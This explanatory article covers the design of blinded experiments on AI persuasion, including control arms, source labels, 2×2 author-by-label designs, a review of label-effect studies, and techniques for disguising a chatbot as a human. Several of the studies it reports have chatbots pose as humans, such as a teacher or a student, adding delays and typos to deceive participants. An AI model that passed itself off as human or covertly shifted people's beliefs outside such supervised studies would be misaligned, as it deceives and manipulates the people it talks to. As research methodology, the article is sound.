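# Blinded experiments for testing whether an AI system has changed a person's or another AI's beliefs

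## What blinding is and who can be blinded in a persuasion study

In a blinded experiment, researchers withhold information from people whose behaviour or judgement it could influence. The method became routine in medicine, where patients who do not know whether they took a drug or a placebo cannot let that knowledge affect how they say they feel. Researchers who study persuasion by AI systems have adopted it because people's reports of their own opinions are at least as easy to bias as their reports of pain.

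Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a housing policy at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, chats about it with an AI system for fifteen minutes, and then rates it at 62. The AI's arguments may have persuaded her. She may also have deferred to her partner because of what she believed it was, such as a well-read machine or a patient human. She may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see a change and raised her rating to please them. Or her rating might have risen without the chat, because she had fifteen minutes to think and few people give exactly the same number twice. We can't tell from the two ratings alone which of these explains the change.

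The persuader is the human or AI system that tries to change a belief, and the recipient is the person or AI whose belief may change. The source label is what the researchers tell the recipient about the persuader, whether or not it is true. The believed source is who or what the recipient thinks the persuader is. A demand effect is a change in the recipient's answers caused by the recipient's guess about what the researchers hope to find.

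Shifts of this size do occur. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate one of ten UK policy stances, hold a text conversation (median 14 minutes) and rate the stance again. The AI persuaders moved agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did.

### Random assignment and the control conversation

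Random assignment places each recipient in a condition, or arm, of the study by chance. This spreads recipients' traits about evenly across the arms, including stubbornness, suggestibility and traits that nobody thought to measure. People who choose to consult an AI about a policy may well differ from people who do not, and random assignment removes that difference from the comparison.

To remove drift, the researchers also need an arm in which nobody tries to persuade. An active control is a comparison arm with a similar exchange on an unrelated topic; Hackenburg and colleagues used a non-political chat with ChatGPT-4o. Suppose agreement rises by an average of 12 points in the persuasion arm and 2 in the control arm. The persuasion effect is the change that the persuasive exchange caused compared with the control exchange, here 12 − 2 = 10 points. Subtracting removes drift, apart from chance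 differences between the arms, but the 10 points still include the effects of the arguments and the believed source, as well as any demand effect.

The control recipients' task determines which effects the subtraction removes. A chat about gardening fills the same time between the same two questionnaires, but it gives the recipient no reason to think about the policy. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with 616 people, the control group recorded their own views aloud so that the comparison would also remove the effect of deliberating alone.

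Some studies have no neutral arm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. The researchers left out a control because earlier work with the same set-up had found essentially no change after chats on an unrelated topic. That is fair for comparing the two arms, since both share any drift. It is weaker for estimating how far either arm moved people, because the estimate then relies on drift measured in other samples.

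Matching participants with live partners can undermine random assignment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisors. The researchers first assigned participants to the human condition with 70% probability, then moved anyone who had found no partner within three minutes to the AI arm. Of the 141 recipients in that arm, 66 had been moved there, so nearly half had arrived when partners were scarce and had sat through a wait. These differences may not have affected the results, but random assignment no longer ensured that the two arms were comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues also had to wait for human partners, and they checked that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait altered the AI's advantage.

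Allocation concealment comes before blinding and means hiding the upcoming assignments from whoever enrols the participants. A research assistant who can see that the next slot belongs to the AI arm might ask a sceptical-looking volunteer to come back in ten minutes, and the arms would then differ before any conversation began. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on medicine's main guideline for reporting randomised trials, allocation concealment protects the assignment sequence until participants are assigned and is always possible, whereas blinding applies after assignment and is sometimes impossible. A server that randomly assigns each person on arrival conceals the allocation automatically, provided nobody can restart the draw, but a laboratory using a sign-up sheet has to arrange concealment itself.

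### The trouble with "double-blind"

The guideline defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatment from people in the trial whom that information might influence. In a persuasion study, blinding is meant to address the believed source and the demand effect, two explanations that random assignment does not rule out.

"Single-blind" usually describes a study in which only the participants do not know which arm they are in. "Double-blind" means that someone else is blinded too, most often the people who treat or assess the participants. The terms are used loosely, as Lang and Stroup (2020) document in *Who knew?*. When researchers asked 91 physicians which groups are blinded in a double-blind trial, they gave 17 different combinations, and 25 textbooks gave nine. Of 83 published trials described as double-blind, 41 did not identify any blinded group. The CONSORT commentary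 also reports a survey of the people who ran 200 double-blind trials. These trials had blinded 18 different combinations of groups, and about one in five had left participants, healthcare providers or data collectors unblinded. Lang and Stroup count eleven groups that a trial could blind, so "double-blind" could refer to any of 55 pairs.

They propose a table that lists, for each group, what information the researchers withheld, how they withheld it and whether the blinding held. The commentary on the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the 30-item checklist that replaced the 2010 version, also recommends that authors report each group's blinding status and stop using terms such as "double-blind" without defining them.

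Lang and Stroup would also drop "observer-blind", which describes a study whose observers did not know which arm a recipient was in. An observer is anyone or anything that elicits, scores or analyses the outcome, including an AI model used as a scorer. Dropping the term seems too strict because it at least identifies who was blinded, though a reader should still ask which observers were blinded and what they could see.

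Hackenburg and colleagues call their experiments "single-blind". According to their methods section, they did not tell recipients whether the partner was human or AI. They also did not ask recipients which they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Each recipient's belief about the source therefore depended on what they made of the conversation. Most recipients in a study may guess the source even if the researchers follow the blinding procedure perfectly.

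### Roles and hidden facts

Blinding in a drug trial mostly hides one fact, which arm a participant is in. In a persuasion study, the arm includes two facts, the persuader's identity (who or what it is) and its purpose (what it is trying to bring about). The study's hypothesis is a third fact that can be hidden.

A study can hide the AI's identity simply by using a neutral word, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* did by referring to "an advisor" in both arms. A study can also hide the AI's purpose, which is easier to overlook. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested the effect of revealing it. Before the conversation, some recipients saw no warning and others saw a general one, and in one of the studies a third group also learned the AI's specific motives. If warnings protect people, as the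 title states, then a study that conceals the AI's purpose measures persuasion of unwarned people, and its result should not be applied to people who know that purpose.

*The AI's Poker Face* asked its one belief question alongside two distractor questions, on social media and climate change. The stated aim was to keep participants from anchoring on their first answer, but the distractors also help hide the hypothesis by making it harder to tell which answer the researchers care about.

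| Role | Can the researchers hide the persuader's identity? | Its purpose? | The study's hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Yes at the start; speed and style may give it away | Yes at the start; the arguments soon show it | Yes, until the debriefing |
| Persuader | No | No, since the persuader must know what to argue for | Yes; a human persuader need not know that an AI arm exists |
| Person running the session | Yes, if software picks the partner | Yes, if software picks the partner | Yes, with a fixed script |
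| Scorer | Yes, if the material carries no names; style may give it away | Only if the scorer sees the answers without the conversation | Yes |
| Analyst | Yes, with arms coded A and B | Yes, with the same codes | Rarely; the analyst often wrote it |

One person may hold two of these roles. When recipients rate their own agreement, they are also the scorers, so the scorers can't be blinded separately. A claim that "the outcome assessors were blind" then depends on how well the recipients were blinded. When the outcome is an essay, an interview or a transcript, separate scorers rate it, and blinding them is worthwhile because scorers who know which arm a recipient was in tend to inflate results. Scorers can also be AI models. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4 evaluated an engagement check that helped decide which recipients stayed in the sample, so it was one of the observers.

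Drug trials prepare researchers least for blinding the persuader. A doctor can hand over a capsule without knowing what it contains, but a persuader has to know which policy they are arguing for. Researchers can still control how much the persuader knows about the contest. Hackenburg and colleagues chose to be open about it. They based most of their debaters' bonuses on performance relative to the AI, and let 43 of the debaters practise against the system that had beaten them. That is the right choice for testing whether experts can win, because it gives the humans every chance, but it would be a poor one for studying how ordinary people persuade when they have no rival in mind.

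In an online study, software usually runs the session, and the wording of its waiting screens takes the place of the experimenter's manner.

### The blindfolds of 1784

Blinding is older than the randomised trial. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier examined "animal magnetism", the physician Franz Mesmer's doctrine that an invisible fluid acting on the body could cure disease. Mesmer's pupil Charles Deslon gave the demonstrations. When he pointed a finger or an iron rod at his patients, some felt heat or pain and others fell into convulsions.

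The commissioners faced the same rival explanations as a modern persuasion researcher. They declined to count cures as evidence, because many sick people recover without treatment. They suspected that poor patients, who were paid and surrounded by physicians, claimed to feel sensations in order to please. They also thought that patients' belief that they were being magnetised might produce all the effects, so they covered the patients' eyes. One woman had felt heat wherever the operator directed his hand. According to *Report of the Committee Appointed by the King*, an English notice of the findings from the same year, everything she said while blindfolded was contradictory.

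In their best experiment, a seamstress known to be sensitive to the treatment had symptoms only when she believed she was being magnetised. The commissioners first sat her facing a closed door and let her believe that Deslon was magnetising her from behind it. He wasn't, but within three minutes she was in convulsions. On another day a commissioner magnetised her through a paper screen for half an hour without her knowledge, and she chatted cheerfully throughout. He then came round the screen and repeated the procedure in plain view, and her symptoms began within three minutes.

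The evidence is thin by present standards. The commissioners tested few people, assigned nobody at random, and recorded the symptoms themselves without being blinded. They did foresee that the operator could leak information. When a blindfolded boy went from tree to tree in Franklin's orchard, looking for the one Deslon had magnetised, some of them stood between the boy and Deslon to block any signal, and the boy fainted at the wrong tree.

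### A conversation cannot have a dummy pill

A drug company can make a placebo that matches the drug in taste, colour and size, although side effects may later reveal who received the drug. In a text conversation, the difference between an AI and a human persuader can show in the first reply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI persuaders averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

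To make the AI harder to recognise, the researchers added an arm in which it replied more slowly and wrote shorter messages. Recipients rated this constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one, but it lost its entire 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation had fallen from about 37 to about 12, and the researchers think that the volume of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. If they are right, the trait that reveals the AI also accounts for much of its persuasiveness, so making the arms look alike means testing a weaker persuader, whereas a drug trial can use identical-looking capsules without changing the drug.

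The conversation can also reveal the study's purpose. After ten minutes of argument for a policy, a recipient can tell that somebody wants her to agree with it, while a recipient in the control arm, who chatted about something neutral, has no such clue. The desire to please the researchers can therefore differ between the arms even when the random assignment is perfect, and subtracting the control arm's result does not remove that difference. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that part of the effect lasted for months, which simple compliance would hardly explain. But only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points survived, and the argument is much weaker for the 11 points that faded.

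Researchers may also want recipients to know that they are dealing with an AI. The CONSORT commentary accepts that some trials should leave patients unblinded, because patients in ordinary care know what they are taking. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a housing policy knows that it is a chatbot, and that knowledge may increase or reduce its influence. An experiment that hides the AI's identity can measure how its messages affect readers who are unsure of their source. To predict how a chatbot affects its users, researchers need an arm in which recipients know the messages come from an AI.

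## Separating what was said from who is believed to have said it

The simplest way to separate a message from its source is to keep the text and change the name on it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did this with students in a history course at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication, which was sometimes trusted by students and sometimes not. The submarine article, for example, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% rated trustworthy. Hovland and Weiss worded every article so that either source could plausibly have written it.

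They also hid the hypothesis from the students, who had given their opinions five days earlier in what looked like a general survey by an unrelated organization. After the reading, the students answered a questionnaire in a different format, and its opinion questions did not mention the sources. Leaving out the sources is worth copying, because the answer to a question such as "Do you agree with Oppenheimer that...?" partly reflects what the student thinks of Oppenheimer.

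When articles carried a trusted name, the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position exceeded the share in which they moved away by 23.0 percentage points. When the same articles carried a distrusted name, the gap was 6.6 points. The difference of 16.4 points is a label effect, meaning the part of a difference in persuasion due to the source label when the messages are held fixed. Students scored about the same on a factual quiz under either kind of name (3.36 and 3.26 out of four), so the name seems to have changed what they accepted rather than what they learned.

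The effect of the named source varied widely by topic. The submarine article produced a net shift of 36% under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s, whereas the cinema article produced a slightly larger shift under a gossip columnist's name (16.7%) than under *Fortune* magazine's (12.9%). These figures are imprecise because each comes from roughly 30 students, but they are a good reason to test a label on several texts.

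Four weeks later the label effect had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of about 12% and 14%, respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had stopped connecting the arguments with their sources. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the pattern is uncertain. Still, a label effect that appears minutes after a conversation may not last, and a follow-up questionnaire that names the source again could revive it.

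### Crossing the real author with the label

Hovland and Weiss varied only the named source. In a study of AI persuasion, the real author also matters, because an AI may choose different arguments than a person would. The author effect is the part of a difference in persuasion that is due to who actually wrote the messages, with the source label held fixed. To measure both the author effect and the label effect, researchers show AI-written and human-written texts under each label, which gives four arms in a 2×2 design.

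The figures below are invented. Each is the average shift in belief towards the persuader's position, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, after subtracting the shift in a control arm.

| | Label says AI | Label says human | Label effect (AI minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Human text | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Author effect (AI minus human) | 5 | 5 | |

Each column compares the authors under one label. The AI's text does 5 points better under either label, so the author effect is 5. Each row compares the labels on one text. Telling recipients that the author is an AI lowers the result by 3 points for either text, so the label effect is −3. The interaction measures whether the label effect depends on the author. It is the difference between the label effects in the two rows, (−3) − (−3) = 0.

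Suppose the researchers had run only an open comparison, in which an AI and a human each persuade under an honest label. They would have found the AI ahead by 2 points (9 versus 7). That figure correctly predicts the AI's lead when both persuaders are honest about who they are, but it greatly understates how well the AI argues, because the label has cancelled more than half of the author effect.

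The open comparison always equals the sum of the average author effect and the average label effect. Write M(author, label) for the mean shift in an arm. Then:

- Average author effect = ½ [M(AI, AI) − M(human, AI) + M(AI, human) − M(human, human)]
- Average label effect = ½ [M(AI, AI) − M(AI, human) + M(human, AI) − M(human, human)]

Adding the two lines cancels the arms with false labels and leaves M(AI, AI) − M(human, human), which is the open comparison. In the example, 5 + (−3) = 2. The control arm's shift also cancels in each of these differences, so a study can estimate author and label effects without a control arm.

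When author and label interact, the average effects can mislead. If human text with an AI label shifted belief by 7 points instead of 4, the AI label would reduce the shift by 3 points for AI text and by nothing for human text, an interaction of −3. The author effect would be 2 points under an AI label and 5 under a human label. The average author effect would be 3.5 and the average label effect −1.5, neither of which matches the effect in any single condition, and the open comparison would still be 2. Researchers should therefore report all four means and expect an imprecise estimate of the interaction, since its standard error is twice that of either average effect.

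Published experiments have found the pattern in the first table, though they measured ratings. *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of pro-vaccination messages by Karinshak and colleagues. Participants rated the AI's messages as more persuasive than human ones, but rated messages as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. The paper also summarises other work in which readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whoever had written them.

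Two of the four arms in a 2×2 design require researchers to deceive recipients, so the study needs ethical review and a debriefing. The design also needs human texts, which cost more to collect than AI texts. Most researchers have settled for fewer arms.

### What the cheaper designs can identify

To compare the designs, suppose that in the invented example, the AI text shifts belief by 11 points and the human text by 6 when neither has a label.

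| Design | Result in the example | What it identifies | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI text, labelled AI or human | 9 against 12 | The label effect on AI text, −3 | The author effect and the interaction |
| The same, plus an arm with no label | 9, 11 and 12 | The AI label costs 2 points and the human label adds 1 | The author effect and the interaction |
| AI and human texts, no labels | 11 against 6 | The author effect among recipients left to guess, 5 | The label effect |
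| AI and human texts, honest labels | 9 against 7 | The sum of author and label effects, 2 | How the sum divides |
| An AI that says it is an AI or a human | 9 against 12, if nothing else changes | The label effect plus the effect of any other change in wording | How much comes from the wording |

Hovland and Weiss noted in a footnote that a difference between two sources' effects does not show whether the trusted name helped or the distrusted one hurt, and that later research would need a neutral baseline, such as an arm without a label. This baseline also has a practical use for AI. A law that requires labels on AI text would leave most human text unlabelled, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label.

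People who see no label still guess who wrote the message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave one group an AI's message and called it "information". Of that group, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The no-label arm therefore measures how people respond under a mix of beliefs about the source, and that mix will change as people get used to AI text.

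A seemingly neutral label, such as "advisor", can still suggest a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), some recipients were told only that they would talk to an "expert". In comments at the end, 45% of them wrote as though the expert had been human.

When texts by an AI and a human both appear without labels, researchers can compare the authors without deceiving anyone. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer and his colleagues did this in three surveys on policies such as gun control and a carbon tax. The AI's messages and the human ones were about equally persuasive. This comparison isolates the effect of authorship only if readers made similar guesses about the source of both kinds of text. If the AI's style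 revealed its source, the result also includes part of the effect a label would have had.

Experimenters cannot replace a label experiment by asking recipients afterwards who they thought they were talking to and comparing the answers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debaters who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view (95% interval 3% to 83%). The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. The beliefs were not assigned at random, and losing an argument may lead a person to conclude that the opponent was an AI.

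### Experiments that found no label effect

Gallegos and colleagues used the design to test the same AI text under different labels. In 2024, they gave each of the 1,601 Americans in their final sample an AI-written message supporting one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. They chose issues that were little discussed and not polarised, so that people would be open to persuasion. The label credited the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale.

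The AI label produced 1.04 points less change than the human label (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). The manipulation worked, as 92% of recipients in the two labelled arms believed their label.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than these intervals support. They are consistent with the AI label reducing the average shift by up to 2.9 points, or nearly a third, compared with a human expert's name. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 3 points, and they accept that they may have missed a smaller one. When they dropped people who did not believe their label, the estimated reduction grew to 1.82 points (−0.10 to 3.74). Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points (0.46 to 5.80), but age was one of five traits the researchers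 tested, and the result only just reached significance after they corrected for that. The evidence against a large effect is better for the comparison with no label, where the reduction is unlikely to exceed 1.7 points.

Both labels also described the source as an expert. Readers may trust an "expert AI model" more than they would trust a message tagged only as "AI-generated", so the study provides little evidence about the shorter tags that platforms might use.

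Boissin and colleagues tested a conversation instead of a fixed text. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued against it over two rounds of conversation. Half the participants were told they were talking to an AI, and half were told they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between the two labels (p > 0.25).

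The article gives no confidence interval for the label's effect, but a reader can estimate one. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of belief extended about 2.4 points either side of the estimate. The label's interval should be about as wide, because the labels also split the sample roughly in half and were part of the same regression. If so, a p-value above 0.25 means the label's estimated effect was smaller than about 1.4 points in either direction. A true effect of nearly 4 points therefore remains possible, compared with an average fall in confidence of about 8 points.

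Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how many times better one statistical model predicted the data than another. Here, the model that predicted the data less well had six extra terms, covering the label, a second manipulation that made the AI sound more human, and their interactions. The Bayes factor is evidence against all six terms together and doesn't measure the strength of evidence against a label effect alone.

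The manipulation was also weak, since only 45% wrote as if the expert were human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people left the study in the expert arm (47.5%) than in the AI arm (42.7%), which can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

Participants who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary, so the model was replying to different messages in the two arms. Hovland and Weiss did not have this problem because they could hold an article fixed while changing its label. In a conversation, researchers can fix only the model and its instructions, so the label effect includes any change in how the recipient talks and how the AI answers.

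In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,198 people to one of four arms: an unrelated video, a video of a human advocate, a chatbot that said it was an AI, or a chatbot that said it was human. Both chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. The outcome was the average of participants' answers to three policy questions, each on a five-point scale.

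Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots moved opinion by 0.363 scale points immediately and by 0.206 after five weeks, when 3,412 people answered again. Claiming to be human made a difference of 0.00 points at first and 0.018 later, with 95% intervals of about −0.06 to 0.06 and −0.06 to 0.09. The later result is much less precise than the immediate one, which is the most precise of the three null findings because its interval includes label effects of at most 18% of the chatbots' total effect.

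The two chatbots may have differed in more than the name they gave. The study's supplement lists separate prompts for an "AI assistant" and a "teacher", and the instructions encouraged the chatbot to build rapport by showing vulnerability. A supposed teacher can do that with stories from the classroom, which an AI can't plausibly tell. The zero result could therefore combine the effect of the label with the effect of different content. The human video persuaded about as well as the chatbots (0.349 points), but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the author either, because watching a video differs from holding a conversation.

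### Experiments that found one

Teigen and colleagues asked 199 people in the UK to read short dialogues in which one character shows another some advice, all of it written by GPT-4. In the health dialogue, Diane shows Robert a post about an invented stomach drug, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take the drug. The average rating was 55.8 when the post was labeled "AI-generated" and 71.2 when it was attributed to an average UK citizen. It was 76.8 when the post was attributed to a doctor and 57.3 when it was attributed to an AI trained on medical data. The differences in the finance and politics dialogues were smaller but in the same direction, and not all of them were statistically significant.

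Part of the 15-point health gap may be due to chance in how participants were assigned. Some read a personal story and others read statistics, and the statistics were more convincing. Under the plain AI label, the story scored 47.9 and the statistics 73.7. The overall average of 55.8 is much closer to the story's score, which implies that about seven in ten of these participants read the story. Weighting the two equally would raise the average to about 61. If the citizen's group was evenly split, the gap would shrink to about 10 points.

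Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that how a conversation partner was labelled affected measured belief. They recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant held. They told some participants that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The same prompts produced the replies in both groups, with delays and occasional spelling mistakes to support the deception. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 5.88 points more under the human label (2.58 to 9.17), in a final sample of 554. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, reasoning that people lose less face when they give way to a machine.

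That estimate is probably too high. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who would otherwise have counted in the human arm, but made no matching exclusions from the AI arm. They found no difference between those removed and those kept in age, education or initial belief, but people who are slow to suspect a machine may also be easier to persuade. If the 87 had been kept and their beliefs had changed as little as those of the AI-label group, the gap would have been about 4 points, or under 2 if their beliefs had not changed at all.

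*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a similar experiment on false political beliefs. Every participant talked to GPT-4o, which was labeled as a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The expert label increased belief change, but the ChatGPT label did not.

Other experiments have found that an AI label makes people more receptive to a message. Walsh reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message that opposed their own view on an issue such as vaccination and credited the same text to an AI or to people. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to the opposing position. In later experiments, they were also more willing to share the arguments or look for more information, and they felt less hostility to the other side. Tormala attributes this to people expecting an AI to be well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them.

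*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people lose that expectation. All 2,144 participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This reduced the change in belief by 28% (16% to 40%). These participants also wrote and argued more, so differences in the conversation may explain some of the reduction.

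### Does the outcome explain the conflict?

The findings look contradictory, possibly because the researchers measured different things. An AI label might lower people's opinion of an argument, or make them more willing to hear it, without changing how much the argument affects their beliefs.

| Study | Human source in the comparison | Outcome | Effect of an AI label compared with the human one |
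|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Change in support, 0–100 | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Change in confidence, 0–100 | Not significant |
| Chen and colleagues | A chatbot claiming to be human | Support, five-point scale | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or social worker | Change in confidence, 0–100 | −5.88 (−9.17 to −2.58) |
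| Goel | Expert | Change in certainty | Less change |
| Teigen and colleagues | Average citizen, health topic | Rated effect on a fictional person, 0–100 | About −15 |
| Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, in Walsh | People | Openness to the opposing view | More open |

Whether a study measured ratings or belief does not fully explain whether it found label effects. Ballot and colleagues found them in measured belief, as did Goel. Gallegos and colleagues also asked recipients how accurate the message was and whether they would share it, and the labels made no significant difference to those ratings either.

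DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this more directly by taking both kinds of measure from the same people, although their label warned of bias and everyone knew the source was an AI. The warning reduced belief change by 0.22 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.33) and the conversation's rated persuasiveness by 0.31 (0.21 to 0.42), so the effect on the rating was perhaps slightly larger. In 1951, students who saw a distrusted name also changed their opinions less and judged the identical article less fair.

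Differences in the outcomes measured still explain some of the disagreement. Teigen and colleagues asked participants to predict Robert's behaviour, and a participant who thinks other people distrust AI will give a low number even if the label has no effect on her. Their question is also close to one about intentions. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. Tormala's result concerns openness, and a person can hear an argument out and still reject it, so the result is compatible with the label having no effect on belief, or even a negative one.

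The human source used for comparison probably matters more than the outcome measured. An AI label has an effect only relative to some alternative, and these experiments used very different alternatives. Tormala says that people dismiss human opponents because they assume those opponents are biased and uninformed. That would give an AI an advantage over such an opponent, but not over a policy expert or a doctor, and Goel's participants changed their beliefs more for an expert than for ChatGPT. In Ballot and colleagues' study, recipients rated the supposed students, journalists and social workers as more neutral than the AI, the reverse of what Tormala's explanation would predict for a typical opponent. Researchers who use a "human" label have to decide what kind of human it describes, and should report the exact wording.

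The effect of a label also depends on what it implies about the content. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and learning that an AI made it removes that evidence. Learning that an AI wrote an argument about drug imports doesn't change the quality of the argument, and readers can still check its facts.

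Ballot and colleagues also suggest that their result may differ from that of Boissin and colleagues because people are warier of AI on health topics, or because they have become warier of AI in general since the earlier study. The two experiments differ in both topic and date, so comparing them cannot test either explanation.

Imprecise estimates also explain some of the conflict. Gallegos and colleagues' results are compatible with an AI label reducing the average shift by up to 30%, and Ballot and colleagues' with a reduction of about 19% or more from the human-labelled chatbot's effect. A 25% reduction would fit both, though it is near the edge of each interval, and removing the 87 doubters probably raised Ballot and colleagues' estimate of the reduction. Chen and colleagues' immediate result is compatible with a reduction of at most 18%, so disclosing the AI probably had a smaller effect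 on their immigration question.

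## Concealing whether the persuader is a human or a machine

Researchers can leave the persuader unlabelled and try to keep the conversation from revealing whether it is a human or a machine. The second step is harder because machines differ from people in reply speed, message length, polish, frequency of typos and breadth of knowledge, and a recipient can notice any of these differences.

### Setting up the conversation

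Human and AI persuaders should write in the same chat window. On *Dyadic* (2026), a platform for conversation research, an AI fills one of the participant slots in a chat room and looks the same as a person unless the researcher gives it a name like "Chatbot". The window should show only plain text, since a model readily produces bold headings and bulleted lists, which people almost never type in a chat. Turn-taking can also reveal the machine, because people often send three short messages in a row, while a model usually sends one and waits. Hackenburg and colleagues removed that difference by enforcing strict turns.

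Software should then match recipients with persuaders live and at random. The wait for a partner is the first timing cue, because an AI is always available and a person may not be. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants assigned an AI partner for a 50-round communication game waited for a random time that imitated matchmaking. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes a study that put a waiting room before the chat for the same purpose.

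A simulated wait for a partner conceals little if it is much shorter than a real one, so the software should sample its length from the waits recorded in the human arm. A stricter method is to hold every recipient until a human persuader is free, and only then randomly assign the recipient to an arm. Recipients in both arms then wait equally long, and a shortage of human persuaders never puts anyone in the AI arm. This method costs more because a paid human persuader sits idle whenever a recipient is assigned to the AI.

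The instructions need a word for the persuader that fits both a human and a machine. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used "an advisor" and included a warning in its instructions that the advisor might not always be correct, which is true of both people and chatbots. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* used "partner", and the *Beyond Words* study named partners by colour (Blue, Green or Red), which avoids any hint that a first name might give. Recipients in both arms should read identical instructions.

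Human persuaders should not be able to paste text. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the human arm. The ban also preserves a difference in polish that the researchers may have hoped to reduce, because people make more mistakes when typing live than when pasting a prepared paragraph. The researchers acknowledge that the ban may have slowed the humans compared with settings where people can use prepared answers. They also stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. A persuader with a second screen can still retype a chatbot's suggestions, so the instructions should forbid this and the platform should record keystroke timing.

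### Disguising the messages

The software can delay the AI's replies to hide its speed, but the pattern of the delays matters as well as their average. *Dyadic* offers a fixed delay, such as two seconds after each human message, or a random one. A fixed delay is still a sign of a machine, because people take longer to write a paragraph than to write "I agree". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* delayed each AI reply by a tenth of a second per character. The median gap between messages was almost the same for the AI (30 seconds) as for people (32 seconds).

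Despite the disguise, nearly all recipients of the AI's advice recognised it as an AI. Its median message had 237 characters and the humans' had 56, so it appeared to write at 120 milliseconds per character, compared with 570 for the humans. At the human pace, a typical AI message would have taken about 135 seconds (237 × 0.57), and the conversations lasted five minutes at most. A researcher therefore can't set the delay without also deciding how long the messages should be.

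There are two ways to reduce the difference in typing errors between human and AI messages. Researchers can add occasional spelling mistakes to the AI's messages, as Ballot and colleagues did, or run every message through the same spelling corrector before the recipient sees it. Correction seems safer, because mistakes inserted by a script may not resemble the ones people make when typing, and they might also make the AI's argument less credible. Correcting spelling changes the human persuaders' messages slightly, but it treats both arms the same way.

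A model's breadth of knowledge is harder to disguise, because it can produce a statistic on almost any policy within seconds. Researchers can narrow the gap by fixing the topics and letting the human persuaders prepare, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they gave professional canvassers the issues seven days ahead. Researchers could also restrict both kinds of persuader to the same fact sheet, although this would take away one of the AI's main advantages.

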